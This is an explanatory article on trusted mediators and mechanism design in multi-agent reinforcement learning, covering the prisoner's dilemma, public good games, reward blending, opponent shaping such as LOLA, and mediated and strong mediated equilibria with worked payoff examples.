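# Trusted mediators and mechanism design in multi-agent learning

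## Self-interested learners and the problem of cooperation

In game theory, a trusted mediator is a third party that can act in a game only for the players who let it choose their move. Game theorists developed the idea in the 2000s. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. These agents are "self-interested" only in the sense that training usually increases each agent's own reward. Groups of such agents often settle into behaviour that leaves every one of them worse off than it could be, mostly because of the games they play and only partly because of how they learn.

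### Games, dominance and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a numerical payoff for every combination of actions. In the simplest games, all players choose once and simultaneously. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing, which either specifies one action or assigns probabilities to several. If it assigns probabilities, its value to the player is the expected payoff, the average weighted by those probabilities.

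The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that brought mediators into the field, use these payoffs, with A's number first in each cell:

| | B defects | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **A defects** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 |
| **A cooperates** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 |

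If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. If B cooperates, A gets 7 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Defection is better for A by 5 in both cases. One action strictly dominates another when it yields a higher payoff whatever the other players do, and an action that dominates all its alternatives is a dominant action. An action weakly dominates another if it never yields a lower payoff and sometimes yields a higher one.

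Many games have no dominant action, so game theorists rely more often on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 0 to −5. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches to defection alone rises from 2 to 7. Both players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation, but the definition considers only changes by a single player.

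Social welfare is the sum of all payoffs, which is 0 when both players defect, 2 when one defects, and 4 when both cooperate. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement and also raises welfare. However, a change can raise welfare without being a Pareto improvement. Going from a lone defection to mutual cooperation doubles welfare from 2 to 4 but lowers the defector's payoff by 5, so the defector has a reason to resist it.

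*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) separates two motives for defecting in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Greed is present when defecting on a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (here 7 against 2). Fear is present when defecting on a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (0 against −5). A remedy that only guarantees B's cooperation would remove A's fear but not A's greed, since A would still gain 5 by defecting.

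### The public good game

The public good game carries the same conflict over to any number of agents, N. Each agent has one unit, which it either contributes to a common pot or keeps back. The pot grows by a factor n, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and every agent receives an equal share of the result whether it contributed or not. Ivanov and colleagues write the payoff of an agent as

(n/N) × (total contributions) − (the agent's own contribution).

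Take N = 3 and n = 2. One contributed unit becomes two, and each of the three agents receives 2/3. The contributor has given up 1 and recovered 2/3, so its own contribution costs it 1/3 on balance, whatever the other two do:

| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping back |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/3 | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1 | 4/3 |

Keeping the unit back (defecting) is therefore the dominant strategy, yet each agent gets 0 if all three defect and 1 if all three contribute. For any n between 1 and N, a contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 1 − n/N and raises the group's total by n − 1. With 25 agents and a factor of 5, another setting that Ivanov and colleagues test, an agent gets back a fifth of the unit it contributes, while the group's total rises by four.

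The bottom row of the table shows free-riding, in which an agent benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. An agent that defects while the other two contribute gets 4/3, more than it would get under full cooperation. The two contributors still get 1/3 each, more than the 0 they would get if everyone defected. With two players, a lone cooperator has no partner and loses, but with three or more, a pair can gain by cooperating even if another agent free-rides.

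### How an agent learns

So far the players know the payoffs and can reason about them. A reinforcement learning agent typically knows neither the payoffs nor the other agents' strategies. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. A policy plays the same role as a strategy in game theory.

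When an interaction lasts for many steps, the reward for an action may arrive late. The agent therefore tries to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards from the present step onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step. The value function V gives the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy.

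Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network with many numerical parameters, and the algorithm moves these in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return. To find that direction it needs a standard of comparison, because a reward of 3 is good news where the agent could expect 1 and bad news where it could expect 5. A second network, the critic, supplies the standard by estimating V. After each step the algorithm computes

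δ = r + γV(o′) − V(o),

where r is the reward just received, o the observation before the action and o′ the observation after it. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and the algorithm makes it more probable. If δ is negative, the action becomes less probable. The critic learns from the same number, through updates that shrink the square of δ. Ivanov and colleagues train each agent in this way with its own policy network and its own critic, and only on its own experience, so that no agent's update contains another agent's reward.

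A Markov game is a game whose circumstances change as the agents act. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) credits the model to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. In each state of the game, every agent chooses an action, and the state and actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent may observe the state in full or only in part. A one-shot game is the special case with a single state and a single step. Ivanov and colleagues also study a longer game, a public good game of ten turns in which agents may put in half of their current holdings each turn and carry the proceeds forward. With three agents and a factor of 2, if all of them contribute every turn, everyone's holdings grow by half each turn and end up more than fifty times as large. Equilibrium is defined as in one-shot games, but with the value function in place of the payoff, so that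 no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

In the prisoner's dilemma above, let A cooperate with probability x and B with probability y. Averaging over the four cells gives A an expected payoff of 7y − 5x. A controls only x, and its payoff rises as x falls, so its gradient points towards less cooperation at every value of y. The same is true of B, whose expected payoff is 7x − 5y. Social welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, is 2x + 2y. It rises with each agent's cooperation, but each agent's update uses only its own payoff.

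Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time. Each then expects a payoff of 1, and an accurate critic will estimate 1. On average, cooperating brings −1.5, which is 2.5 below the estimate, and defecting brings 3.5, which is 2.5 above it. The algorithm therefore makes both agents more likely to defect. As B defects more, A's average payoff and its critic's estimate fall, but defecting still brings A 5 more than cooperating. Training therefore continues to favor defection, and each agent's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.

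Experiments confirm this. After training in the prisoner's dilemma, Ivanov and colleagues' two agents cooperated with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001. In the one-shot public good game, where the best attainable score is 1, groups of three agents scored 0.012 and groups of 10 and 25 scored 0. The agents learned the only equilibrium of each game, and a more capable learner would do the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the recent language models it tested defect in one-shot dilemmas, without any training on the games.

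Repeated interaction can help in theory, because two agents can base their policies on what happened before. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, or 2/(1 − γ), while an agent that defects gets 7 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is an equilibrium if 2/(1 − γ) is at least 7, which requires γ to be at least 5/7 (about 0.71). But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and learners may end up in either.

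Self-interested learners tend to end up defecting even when a better, cooperative equilibrium exists. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) let two policy-gradient agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents remembered the last round's actions, and play began as if both had just cooperated, the starting point most favourable to cooperation. They cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation dominant, which removed the dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute this to basins of attraction, the sets of starting policies from which learning leads to a given equilibrium. Many starting points lead to constant defection, which is a simple policy. A policy that sustains cooperation has to reward cooperation and punish defection, and it is beneficial only when the partner has learned something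 similar. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, a learning rule that takes the opponent's learning into account and can arrive at tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. Ivanov and colleagues object that LOLA is limited to two players and assumes the opponent also learns by gradient steps.

### Choosing the rules

If the game itself is the problem, one can try to change it. Suppose an authority imposes a fine of 6 on each defector in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting now yields 1 instead of 7 against a cooperator and −6 instead of 0 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy without any change to the agents or how they learn.

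Mechanism design is the general study of such choices. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Roughgarden, 2016) calls it "the science of rule-making". The designer of a mechanism takes the participants' interests as given and looks for rules under which self-interested behaviour produces a good result. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) traces the theory to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every combination of messages.

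The usual illustration is a sealed-bid auction, in which a seller wants a single item to go to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know their valuations. If the seller asks for valuations and gives the item for free to the bidder who reports the highest, every bidder has a reason to exaggerate. If the winner must pay its own bid, a bidder who bids its full valuation gains nothing by winning. All bidders therefore bid below their valuations, each by an amount that depends on its guesses about the other bidders.

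In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, a bid of 10 wins and yields a gain of 3. A bid of 8 yields the same gain, while a bid of 6 forfeits it. If the highest rival bid is 12, a bid of 10 loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 13 wins the item at a loss of 2. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) gives the general proof in much the same way. A bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, not the price it pays, and an honest bid wins just when winning is worth at least as much as losing.

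The auction thus has two properties that any voluntary arrangement among self-interested agents needs in some form. It is incentive-compatible, because honest bidding is each participant's best strategy. It is also individually rational, because an honest participant never does worse than by staying away, since losers pay nothing and the winner never pays more than its valuation. When everyone bids honestly, the item goes to whoever values it most.

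The two properties sometimes require giving up efficiency. The Academy describes a seller and a buyer of a piano, each of whom knows only their own valuation, with both valuations equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is efficient whenever the buyer values the piano more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can achieve this if the parties are free to decline to take part and to misreport their valuations. Under the best mechanism, they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which covers 9 in 16 of the cases where both could have gained. The Academy adds that an efficient outcome for public goods may require substantial departures from unanimous decision-making, such as a tax on potential users.

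The piano case depends on private information. Neither base game above has any, since the players know all the payoffs, and the only difficulty is the gain from defecting. The point about compulsion still applies. The fine of 6 works because no player can refuse it. Tewolde and colleagues consider only a milder kind of mechanism, which is added to an existing game, lets players act exactly as before, and brings in no payoffs from outside. A mediator is a mechanism of this kind, because it adds only the option to delegate one's move, which agents are free to ignore.

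## Boundaries and identities: cooperation without merging the agents

A researcher who programs all the agents in a game can rewrite their rewards so that each agent also gains when the others do, which is simpler than adding a mediator. According to Ivanov and colleagues, most research on cooperation among self-interested learners does some version of this. They argue that it does not solve the problem of cooperation, and propose mediators as an alternative.

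### The argument against merged rewards

Agents in a mixed-motive game have separate interests that partly align and partly conflict. In a team game, all agents share one objective, so a designer can pool anything that helps the team. Treating total reward as a shared goal in a mixed-motive game assumes away the conflict that makes cooperation hard.

Blending the agents' rewards, on this view, changes the game instead of solving it. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. A's payoff is 7y − 5x and B's is 7x − 5y. Now let each agent learn from a mixture, with weight 1 − w on its own payoff and weight w on the other's. A's reward becomes

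(1 − w)(7y − 5x) + w(7x − 5y) = (12w − 5)x + (7 − 12w)y.

Once w exceeds 5/12 (about 0.42), cooperating raises A's reward whatever B does. At w = 1/2, each agent receives half the sum of the payoffs, which is 0 if both defect, 1 if one defects and 2 if both cooperate. A still maximizes its own reward, but the game is no longer a dilemma.

A selfish agent can exploit an agent with blended rewards. Suppose B learns with w = 1/2, while A learns only from its own payoff and defects. B's blended reward is then 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so B keeps cooperating and gets an original payoff of −5 while A gets 7. More training does not help B, because A's gain offsets B's loss in the blended reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes the general pattern that selfish agents do better than prosocial ones within a group, while prosocial groups do better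 than selfish groups. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), agents with a stronger built-in concern for others' rewards removed significantly more pollution from a shared river than their less concerned peers, who also benefited from the cleaner river.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that cooperation should be an equilibrium, and they call such cooperation conditional. Unconditional cooperation maximizes social welfare whether or not any agent would gain by deviating. They adapted the distinction from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which contrasts cooperating regardless of what others do with cooperating only if others cooperate. The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. Under the fine of 6 described earlier, both agents cooperate whatever the other does, so their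 cooperation is unconditional in Zhao and Lu's sense, but it is also an equilibrium and therefore conditional in Ivanov's.

The fine and the mediator also change the game, so the argument cannot rest on that complaint alone. Ivanov and colleagues concede that the distinction is unclear, since an agent's built-in concern for others could be redescribed as a payment from a third party. They answer that anyone who sees it as a payment should ask how small it can be, and that none of the work they review on built-in preferences does so. Later papers have taken up the question. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* proposes transfers just large enough to align individual and group incentives, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) looks for how much of their rewards initially selfish agents must exchange before they cooperate. In the prisoner's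 dilemma above, that threshold is w = 5/12.

An agent with blended rewards is not always easy to exploit. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich build agents that begin by cooperating, retaliate against defection and later try to return to cooperation. Each agent does this by switching between a fully cooperative policy and a defecting one. Ivanov and colleagues object that the reciprocity of such agents comes from a rule of thumb the designer wrote in rather than from the agents' own interests.

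### Four things a boundary can enclose

Ivanov and colleagues want cooperation to respect agents' "identities and boundaries", and they take equilibrium as the test of respect. But the techniques they criticize differ in what they merge:

| What the boundary encloses | Techniques that cross it |
|---|---|
| An agent's interests, as its reward expresses them | Shared rewards, built-in prosocial preferences |
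| Its control over its own actions | A central controller that moves for everyone |
| Its information | Pooled observations |
| Its identity as a distinct learner with its own parameters | Shared networks, learning rules that read another agent's parameters |

Merging agents' interests often works when the designer can do it for every agent. A common test is the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns one point for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its color, so agents that collect indiscriminately earn nothing on average. In a version of this task in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), selfish agents never learned to spare each other's coins, and their collective return stayed at zero. Agents whose reward gave equal weight to the other's reward did learn to spare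 them.

Agents can still struggle to coordinate when their interests no longer conflict. In one environment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, seven agents exchanged rewards until each kept about a seventh of its own, so they effectively shared a single team reward. Together they still earned less than one trained agent could earn while the other six stood idle in a corner.

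Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that rewriting agents' rewards assumes someone can force them to be prosocial. They instead let each agent give away some of its reward when its own policy selects that action. Gifting made agents more likely to reach the better outcome in risky coordination games. That outcome is already an equilibrium in those games, so the result does not show that gifting would overcome the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

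A central controller chooses every agent's action, so no agent can deviate and the question of equilibrium does not arise. One drawback is computational. In the public good game with 25 agents, a single policy for the whole group would have to choose among 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations of actions. A mediator also chooses actions for agents, but only for those that delegate to it.

A designer who can read every agent's observations can pool them directly. But if the agents have to report their observations, a self-interested agent may gain by misleading the others, just as a bidder may gain by exaggerating its valuation. Ivanov and colleagues criticize a method that trains agents to send influential messages for not considering the agents' incentives to manipulate one another.

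Shared networks give all agents the same policy. Ivanov and colleagues say that this hardwires reciprocity, because an agent that tries to exploit others is automatically treated the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared policy means that x and y are the same number p. Each agent then expects 7p − 5p = 2p, which is highest under full cooperation. Training favors cooperation only if the update rule takes the sharing into account. If the rule counts the effect of a change in p on both agents' moves, it finds a gain of 2 per unit of p for each agent. If it treats the other agent's move as fixed, it finds a loss of 5 per unit of p for each agent and pushes the shared policy towards defection.

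### Reading another learner's parameters

LOLA, the learning rule mentioned earlier, keeps the networks separate but lets each agent read the other's. An ordinary learner A tries to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B), its value given both agents' parameters, as if B's parameters θ_B stood still. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, have A raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B) instead, where Δθ_B is the step that B is about to take to raise its own value. That step depends on A's policy, so A's update gains a term proportional to

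(∂V_A/∂θ_B) × (∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B).

The first factor measures how much a change in B's policy would help A, and the second measures how a change in A's policy would alter B's next learning step. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, V_B is 7x − 5y. Cooperating lowers B's payoff by 5 whatever A does, so the second factor is zero and LOLA makes no difference. In a repeated game, A's policy can respond to B's earlier moves. B's gain from cooperating then depends on A's policy, and the extra term can lead A to reward B's cooperation.

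Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA agents, which shape other agents' learning, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. The ordinary learner still did better than it would have against another ordinary learner, so shaping another agent's learning need not harm that agent.

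Access to the other agent's parameters matters for these results. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color when they had this access, but the share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behavior. Collecting coins indiscriminately would give 50%. Foerster and colleagues say that their derivation holds for any number of agents, though they experimented with only two, which contradicts Ivanov's criticism that LOLA applies only to two players. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) discusses a deeper flaw, which is that each LOLA agent assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, even when both use LOLA and the assumption is false.

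Later methods drop some of these requirements. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes methods in which an agent learns over many episodes how its actions affect other agents' updates, without needing a formula for those updates. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which handles more than two agents and incomplete observations.

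Agents can learn to cooperate without knowing each other's parameters or learning rules. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played another learner in half of its episodes and a randomly chosen fixed strategy in the other half, and had to infer the kind of partner from the history of play. The learners came to cooperate, but they defected when the researchers told them at the start of each episode which kind of partner they had, including the exact parameters of any fixed strategy.

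Weis and colleagues attribute the result to mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner during an episode can be extorted, because the partner can steer it towards cooperating on unequal terms. In a separate experiment, they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and with further training both did. An agent that knows its partner from the outset does not need to adapt during play, so this process never starts. The evidence comes from a single two-player game, but there separate identities did not prevent cooperation.

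### Boundaries as channels of influence

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, gives the word a more exact meaning. Critch divides the world into a living system's interior, its environment and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, which carries influence inwards (perception, for example), and an active part, which carries it outwards (action, for example). Infiltration is information from the environment that reaches the interior or the active part without passing through the passive part. Exfiltration is information that leaves the interior without passing through the active part. A boundary is perfect if both are zero. Real boundaries are only approximate, and the system's own decisions help maintain them.

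Critch's definition applies to a learning agent if one treats its network as the interior, its observations and rewards as perception, and its moves as action. A LOLA agent that reads B's parameters gets information that B's moves did not carry, which is exfiltration. If A and B share a network, A's experience changes B's policy even though B never observed that experience, which is infiltration. Shared rewards involve neither, because they reach an agent through its ordinary reward signal. Critch's measures therefore do not detect the kind of merging that Ivanov and colleagues criticize most. They also do not detect the extortion in the experiments by Weis and colleagues, which worked entirely through moves that the victim observed. Critch's concept is about protecting how a system makes its decisions, whereas equilibrium is a condition on payoffs.

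Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, the exchange crosses both boundaries but violates neither if each organism opens according to its own way of making decisions. Delegation to a mediator is similar because the agent's own policy selects the mediator, though that doesn't settle whether the agreement is voluntary. Critch suggests that norms of respect for boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, but he labels this idea speculation.

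### What counts as one agent

Respecting the boundaries between agents requires knowing where they lie, and in software the designer partly decides that. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, considers self-driving cars of the same make that receive the same software updates, perhaps based on data recorded by some of those cars. He writes that it is awkward to think of each car as having its own AI agent, since they all contribute to one larger system and benefit from it. Yet an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private.

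Conitzer points out that the boundaries "need not be the same for each aspect". For example, cars could share all their data but still make selfish decisions, or make altruistic decisions while sharing little data. If a designer erases a system's memory whenever it begins to serve a new user, or keeps two of its parts from sharing information, one may regard the result as several agents. The four boundaries above are separate design choices, and a system can count as one agent for some purposes and several for others.

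In another of Conitzer's examples, two cars of the same make meet on the road and face a prisoner's dilemma. Driving aggressively is dominant for each car, but both do better if both drive defensively. Standard game theory recommends aggression, since neither car's choice causes the other's. But both cars run the same algorithm and will therefore do the same thing, so it may seem that even a selfish car should drive defensively. The two updates for a shared network differ in a similar way, since only one of them treats the other agent's move as fixed. Conitzer does not settle on a general theory of such choices, but he notes that whoever designs the algorithm can commit both cars to defensive driving in advance and might as well do so.

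### Three objections

Conitzer's cars suggest a limit to Ivanov and colleagues' argument against merging rewards, which applies where the people behind the machines have separate interests. It doesn't cover a company that owns a fleet of delivery robots and bears all their costs. Those robots share a single objective and form a team, so the company loses nothing by merging their rewards. Ivanov and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, whose designer can set the car's reward but not the passenger's. A car that gives way for the sake of total welfare may deliver its passenger late, and no change to the car's reward makes the passenger mind less. Passengers can also refuse to buy such a car. Conitzer cites research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggesting that people would be unlikely to buy cars that did not put their occupants first. Cars that did so might therefore prevent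 more deaths overall, because more people would switch to a safer technology. In these cases, the relevant boundaries are between people or firms with separate stakes, and these may not match the boundaries between machines.

Equilibrium is also not enough, because mutual defection is an equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues therefore ask for a "socially beneficial" equilibrium, but this does not determine how the agents divide the benefit. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma B always cooperates while A defects in every fourth round, and that any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever. A averages 3.25 per round and B 0.25. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, neither gains by departing, and their total welfare is 3.5 out of a possible 4, yet B is barely better off than under constant defection. Equilibrium also does not guarantee that the agents stayed separate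 while they learned. Ivanov and colleagues class LOLA as a route to conditional cooperation because it can arrive at tit-for-tat, even though its agents read each other's parameters during learning.

The most direct objection is that Ivanov's own mediator pools information during training. A single critic receives every agent's observations and learns from every agent's rewards. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the mediator needs this critic only during training. When it plays, it chooses a member's move from that member's own observation and the list of agents that have delegated. The agents still learn separately. This answer is adequate in a simulation, where the researcher already holds all the data, but passengers' preferences would have to come from the passengers, which raises the question of how to protect private reports. The critic also covers agents that have not delegated,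 because the mediator needs estimates of how well they do outside. In this design, an agent that stays out therefore keeps control of its moves, but its observations and rewards are still used to train the mediator.

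## A mediator that acts for those who delegate

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, defined the mediator for games played once. Their mediator follows a fixed plan rather than learning one, and the agents know the plan when they decide whether to delegate.

### The definition

A mediator has a finite set of messages M_i for each agent i, and a rule c_C for each possible coalition C. An agent delegates by sending one of its messages; otherwise it chooses its own action, as in the base game. The rule c_C takes the messages of the coalition's members and returns a joint strategy, a probability distribution over combinations of their actions. The mediator draws one combination and plays it.

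A joint strategy can achieve outcomes that separate strategies cannot. A mediator can toss one coin to decide which of two drivers goes left and which goes right. Two drivers who toss their own coins end up on the same road half the time.

The mediator's plan has to cover every coalition that could form, including those not expected to form. Two agents can form three non-empty coalitions, three can form seven, and 25 can form more than 33 million. Agents that don't delegate choose their actions at the same time as the mediator, so the plan can depend on who delegates but not on what the others do.

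A minimal mediator accepts only one message, "I delegate". Each agent then has its old actions plus one more, and the mediator's plan specifies one joint strategy for each coalition of delegating agents. Ivanov and colleagues point out that an agent cannot delegate and then deviate, because the mediator acts for it. It can deviate only by not delegating. If delegating is a best response for every agent when all the others delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

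### The mediated prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section and add a minimal mediator with the following plan. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. The two-by-two table becomes three-by-three:

| | B defects | B cooperates | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A defects** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **A cooperates** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
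| **A delegates** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the base game. If A delegates and B does not, the mediator defects for A, so the first two cells of the bottom row repeat those of the top row. The same applies to the right-hand column, with the roles reversed. Only the bottom right cell is new. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both and each gets 2.

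If B delegates, A gets 0 by defecting, −5 by cooperating and 2 by delegating. Delegating is therefore A's best response and, by symmetry, B's, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. An agent that delegates risks nothing, because the mediator cooperates only when it controls both moves. This removes fear as a motive for defecting. It also removes greed, because an agent that leaves the coalition has no cooperator to exploit.

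Ivanov and colleagues call delegating the dominant action. It strictly dominates cooperating but only weakly dominates defecting. Delegating and defecting both yield 0 against a partner that defects and 7 against a partner that cooperates. If B delegates with probability p, A gains 2p by delegating instead of defecting. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by being the only one to delegate.

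No better plan would remove that equilibrium. A mediator adds better equilibria, which the agents still have to find, but every equilibrium of the base game survives. When all the others stay out, the mediator controls a single agent and can only play a strategy that this agent could have played itself, so delegating alone can never beat the agent's own best action. Tewolde and colleagues likewise note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism they study.

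### Minimal mediators and symmetric games

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a minimal mediator can implement any mediated equilibrium. If a mediator accepts many messages and each agent sends a particular one in equilibrium, the designer can delete the others and replace the remaining one with "I delegate." The mediator still plays the same joint strategy for each coalition, so leaving has the same consequences as before. The agents also have fewer ways to deviate, so the equilibrium survives. This reasoning relies on everyone knowing the payoffs. If the agents had private valuations, like bidders in an auction, their messages could carry information that the mediator needs.

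Ivanov and colleagues' other main result is that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium that maximizes social welfare. A game is symmetric if all agents have the same actions and swapping two agents' actions swaps their payoffs. They conclude that letting agents stay out does not reduce the welfare achievable in such games.

The proof for deviations by single agents starts with W, the highest possible welfare among N agents. When all of them delegate, the mediator picks an outcome with welfare W and assigns the roles in it at random, so each agent has an expected payoff of W/N. The mediator then needs a threat that gives an agent who leaves at most W/N.

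An agent's security level v is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. By the minimax theorem, a mediator that coordinates the other agents' moves can hold an outsider's expected payoff to at most v. In a symmetric game, v is no higher than W/N. A strategy that guarantees v to one agent guarantees it to every agent, so if all N agents played it, welfare would be at least N × v, and welfare cannot exceed W.

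Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, call this technique "randomize among social optima". They study games in which each player chooses a machine to run a job, and they measure waiting time instead of payoffs. In one of their examples, with ten players and convenient numbers, machine L takes 1.1 hours however many jobs it has. Machine R takes no time if it has at most nine jobs, but one hour if it has all ten. R is always faster than L, so everyone chooses R and the ten players wait ten hours in total. If one of them used L, the total would fall to 1.1 hours, but that player would wait 1.1 hours instead of one.

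When all ten players delegate, the mediator picks one job at random for L, and each player expects to wait 0.11 hours. If one player doesn't delegate, the mediator sends the other nine jobs to R, and that player waits at least an hour on either machine. Delegating is therefore a best response, and the total wait is the lowest possible.

Symmetry allows the players to share the bad role by lot. When they differ, the welfare-maximizing outcome may always put the same player in that role. Davis and colleagues give a case with two jobs, one of size 1 and one of size 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The delay on machine L equals the total size of the jobs on it, and machine R is about 3.83 times slower. Social cost here is the sum of the delays weighted by job size:

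| Small job | Large job | Small job's delay | Large job's delay | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 3.41 | 3.41 | 11.66 |
| R | L | 3.83 | 2.41 | 9.66 |
| L | R | 1.00 | 9.24 | 23.31 |

The best outcome sends the small job to R, where it waits 3.83. But its owner can choose L and wait at most 3.41, whatever the mediator does with the large job. The owner will therefore not delegate to a mediator that always picks the best outcome.

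The mediator could compensate the small job by sometimes sending the large job to R instead. It would have to do so about 15% of the time to bring the small job's expected delay down to 3.41, and the expected social cost would rise to 11.66. That is no better than leaving both jobs on L, as the players do without a mediator. The social cost of the best mediated equilibrium is thus 21% above the optimum.

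Davis and colleagues prove that 21% is the largest possible gap for two jobs when delay is proportional to load. For more jobs, they know only that the worst ratio lies between 1.21 and 2.62. If delay can rise with load in any pattern, the best mediated equilibrium in some games is no better than the best Nash equilibrium of the base game.

### When groups leave together

A strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no group of players can benefit all its members by changing strategies together. Such equilibria rarely exist without a mediator, and Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced mediators mainly to make them more common. A strong mediated equilibrium is a mediated equilibrium that also rules out these joint deviations.

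Mutual delegation in the mediated prisoner's dilemma passes the test, because no combination of actions gives both agents a payoff above 2. Mutual defection fails it, since both gain by switching to delegation together. Agents that can agree on joint moves would therefore leave that equilibrium, although neither would do so on its own.

With three or more agents, symmetry alone does not guarantee protection against groups. Suppose three agents each propose a division of 3 units, and a division takes effect if at least two agents propose it. If no two proposals match, everyone gets nothing. A mediator can propose equal shares when all three delegate, and a division that gives nothing to the agent that leaves when only one does. Each agent then gets 1 if all delegate and would get 0 if it were the only one to leave, so full delegation is a mediated equilibrium.

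However, two agents that leave together can award themselves 1.5 each, and the mediator cannot stop them with only the third agent's vote. No other plan would prevent this, because under any division of the 3 units, some two agents receive at most 2 between them and can take all 3 by leaving together. The game has a welfare-maximizing mediated equilibrium but no strong one.

Strong mediated equilibria are also harder to compute because the number of groups that might deviate doubles with each additional agent. Ivanov and colleagues leave learning such equilibria to future work. They designed their training only to deter single agents from leaving.

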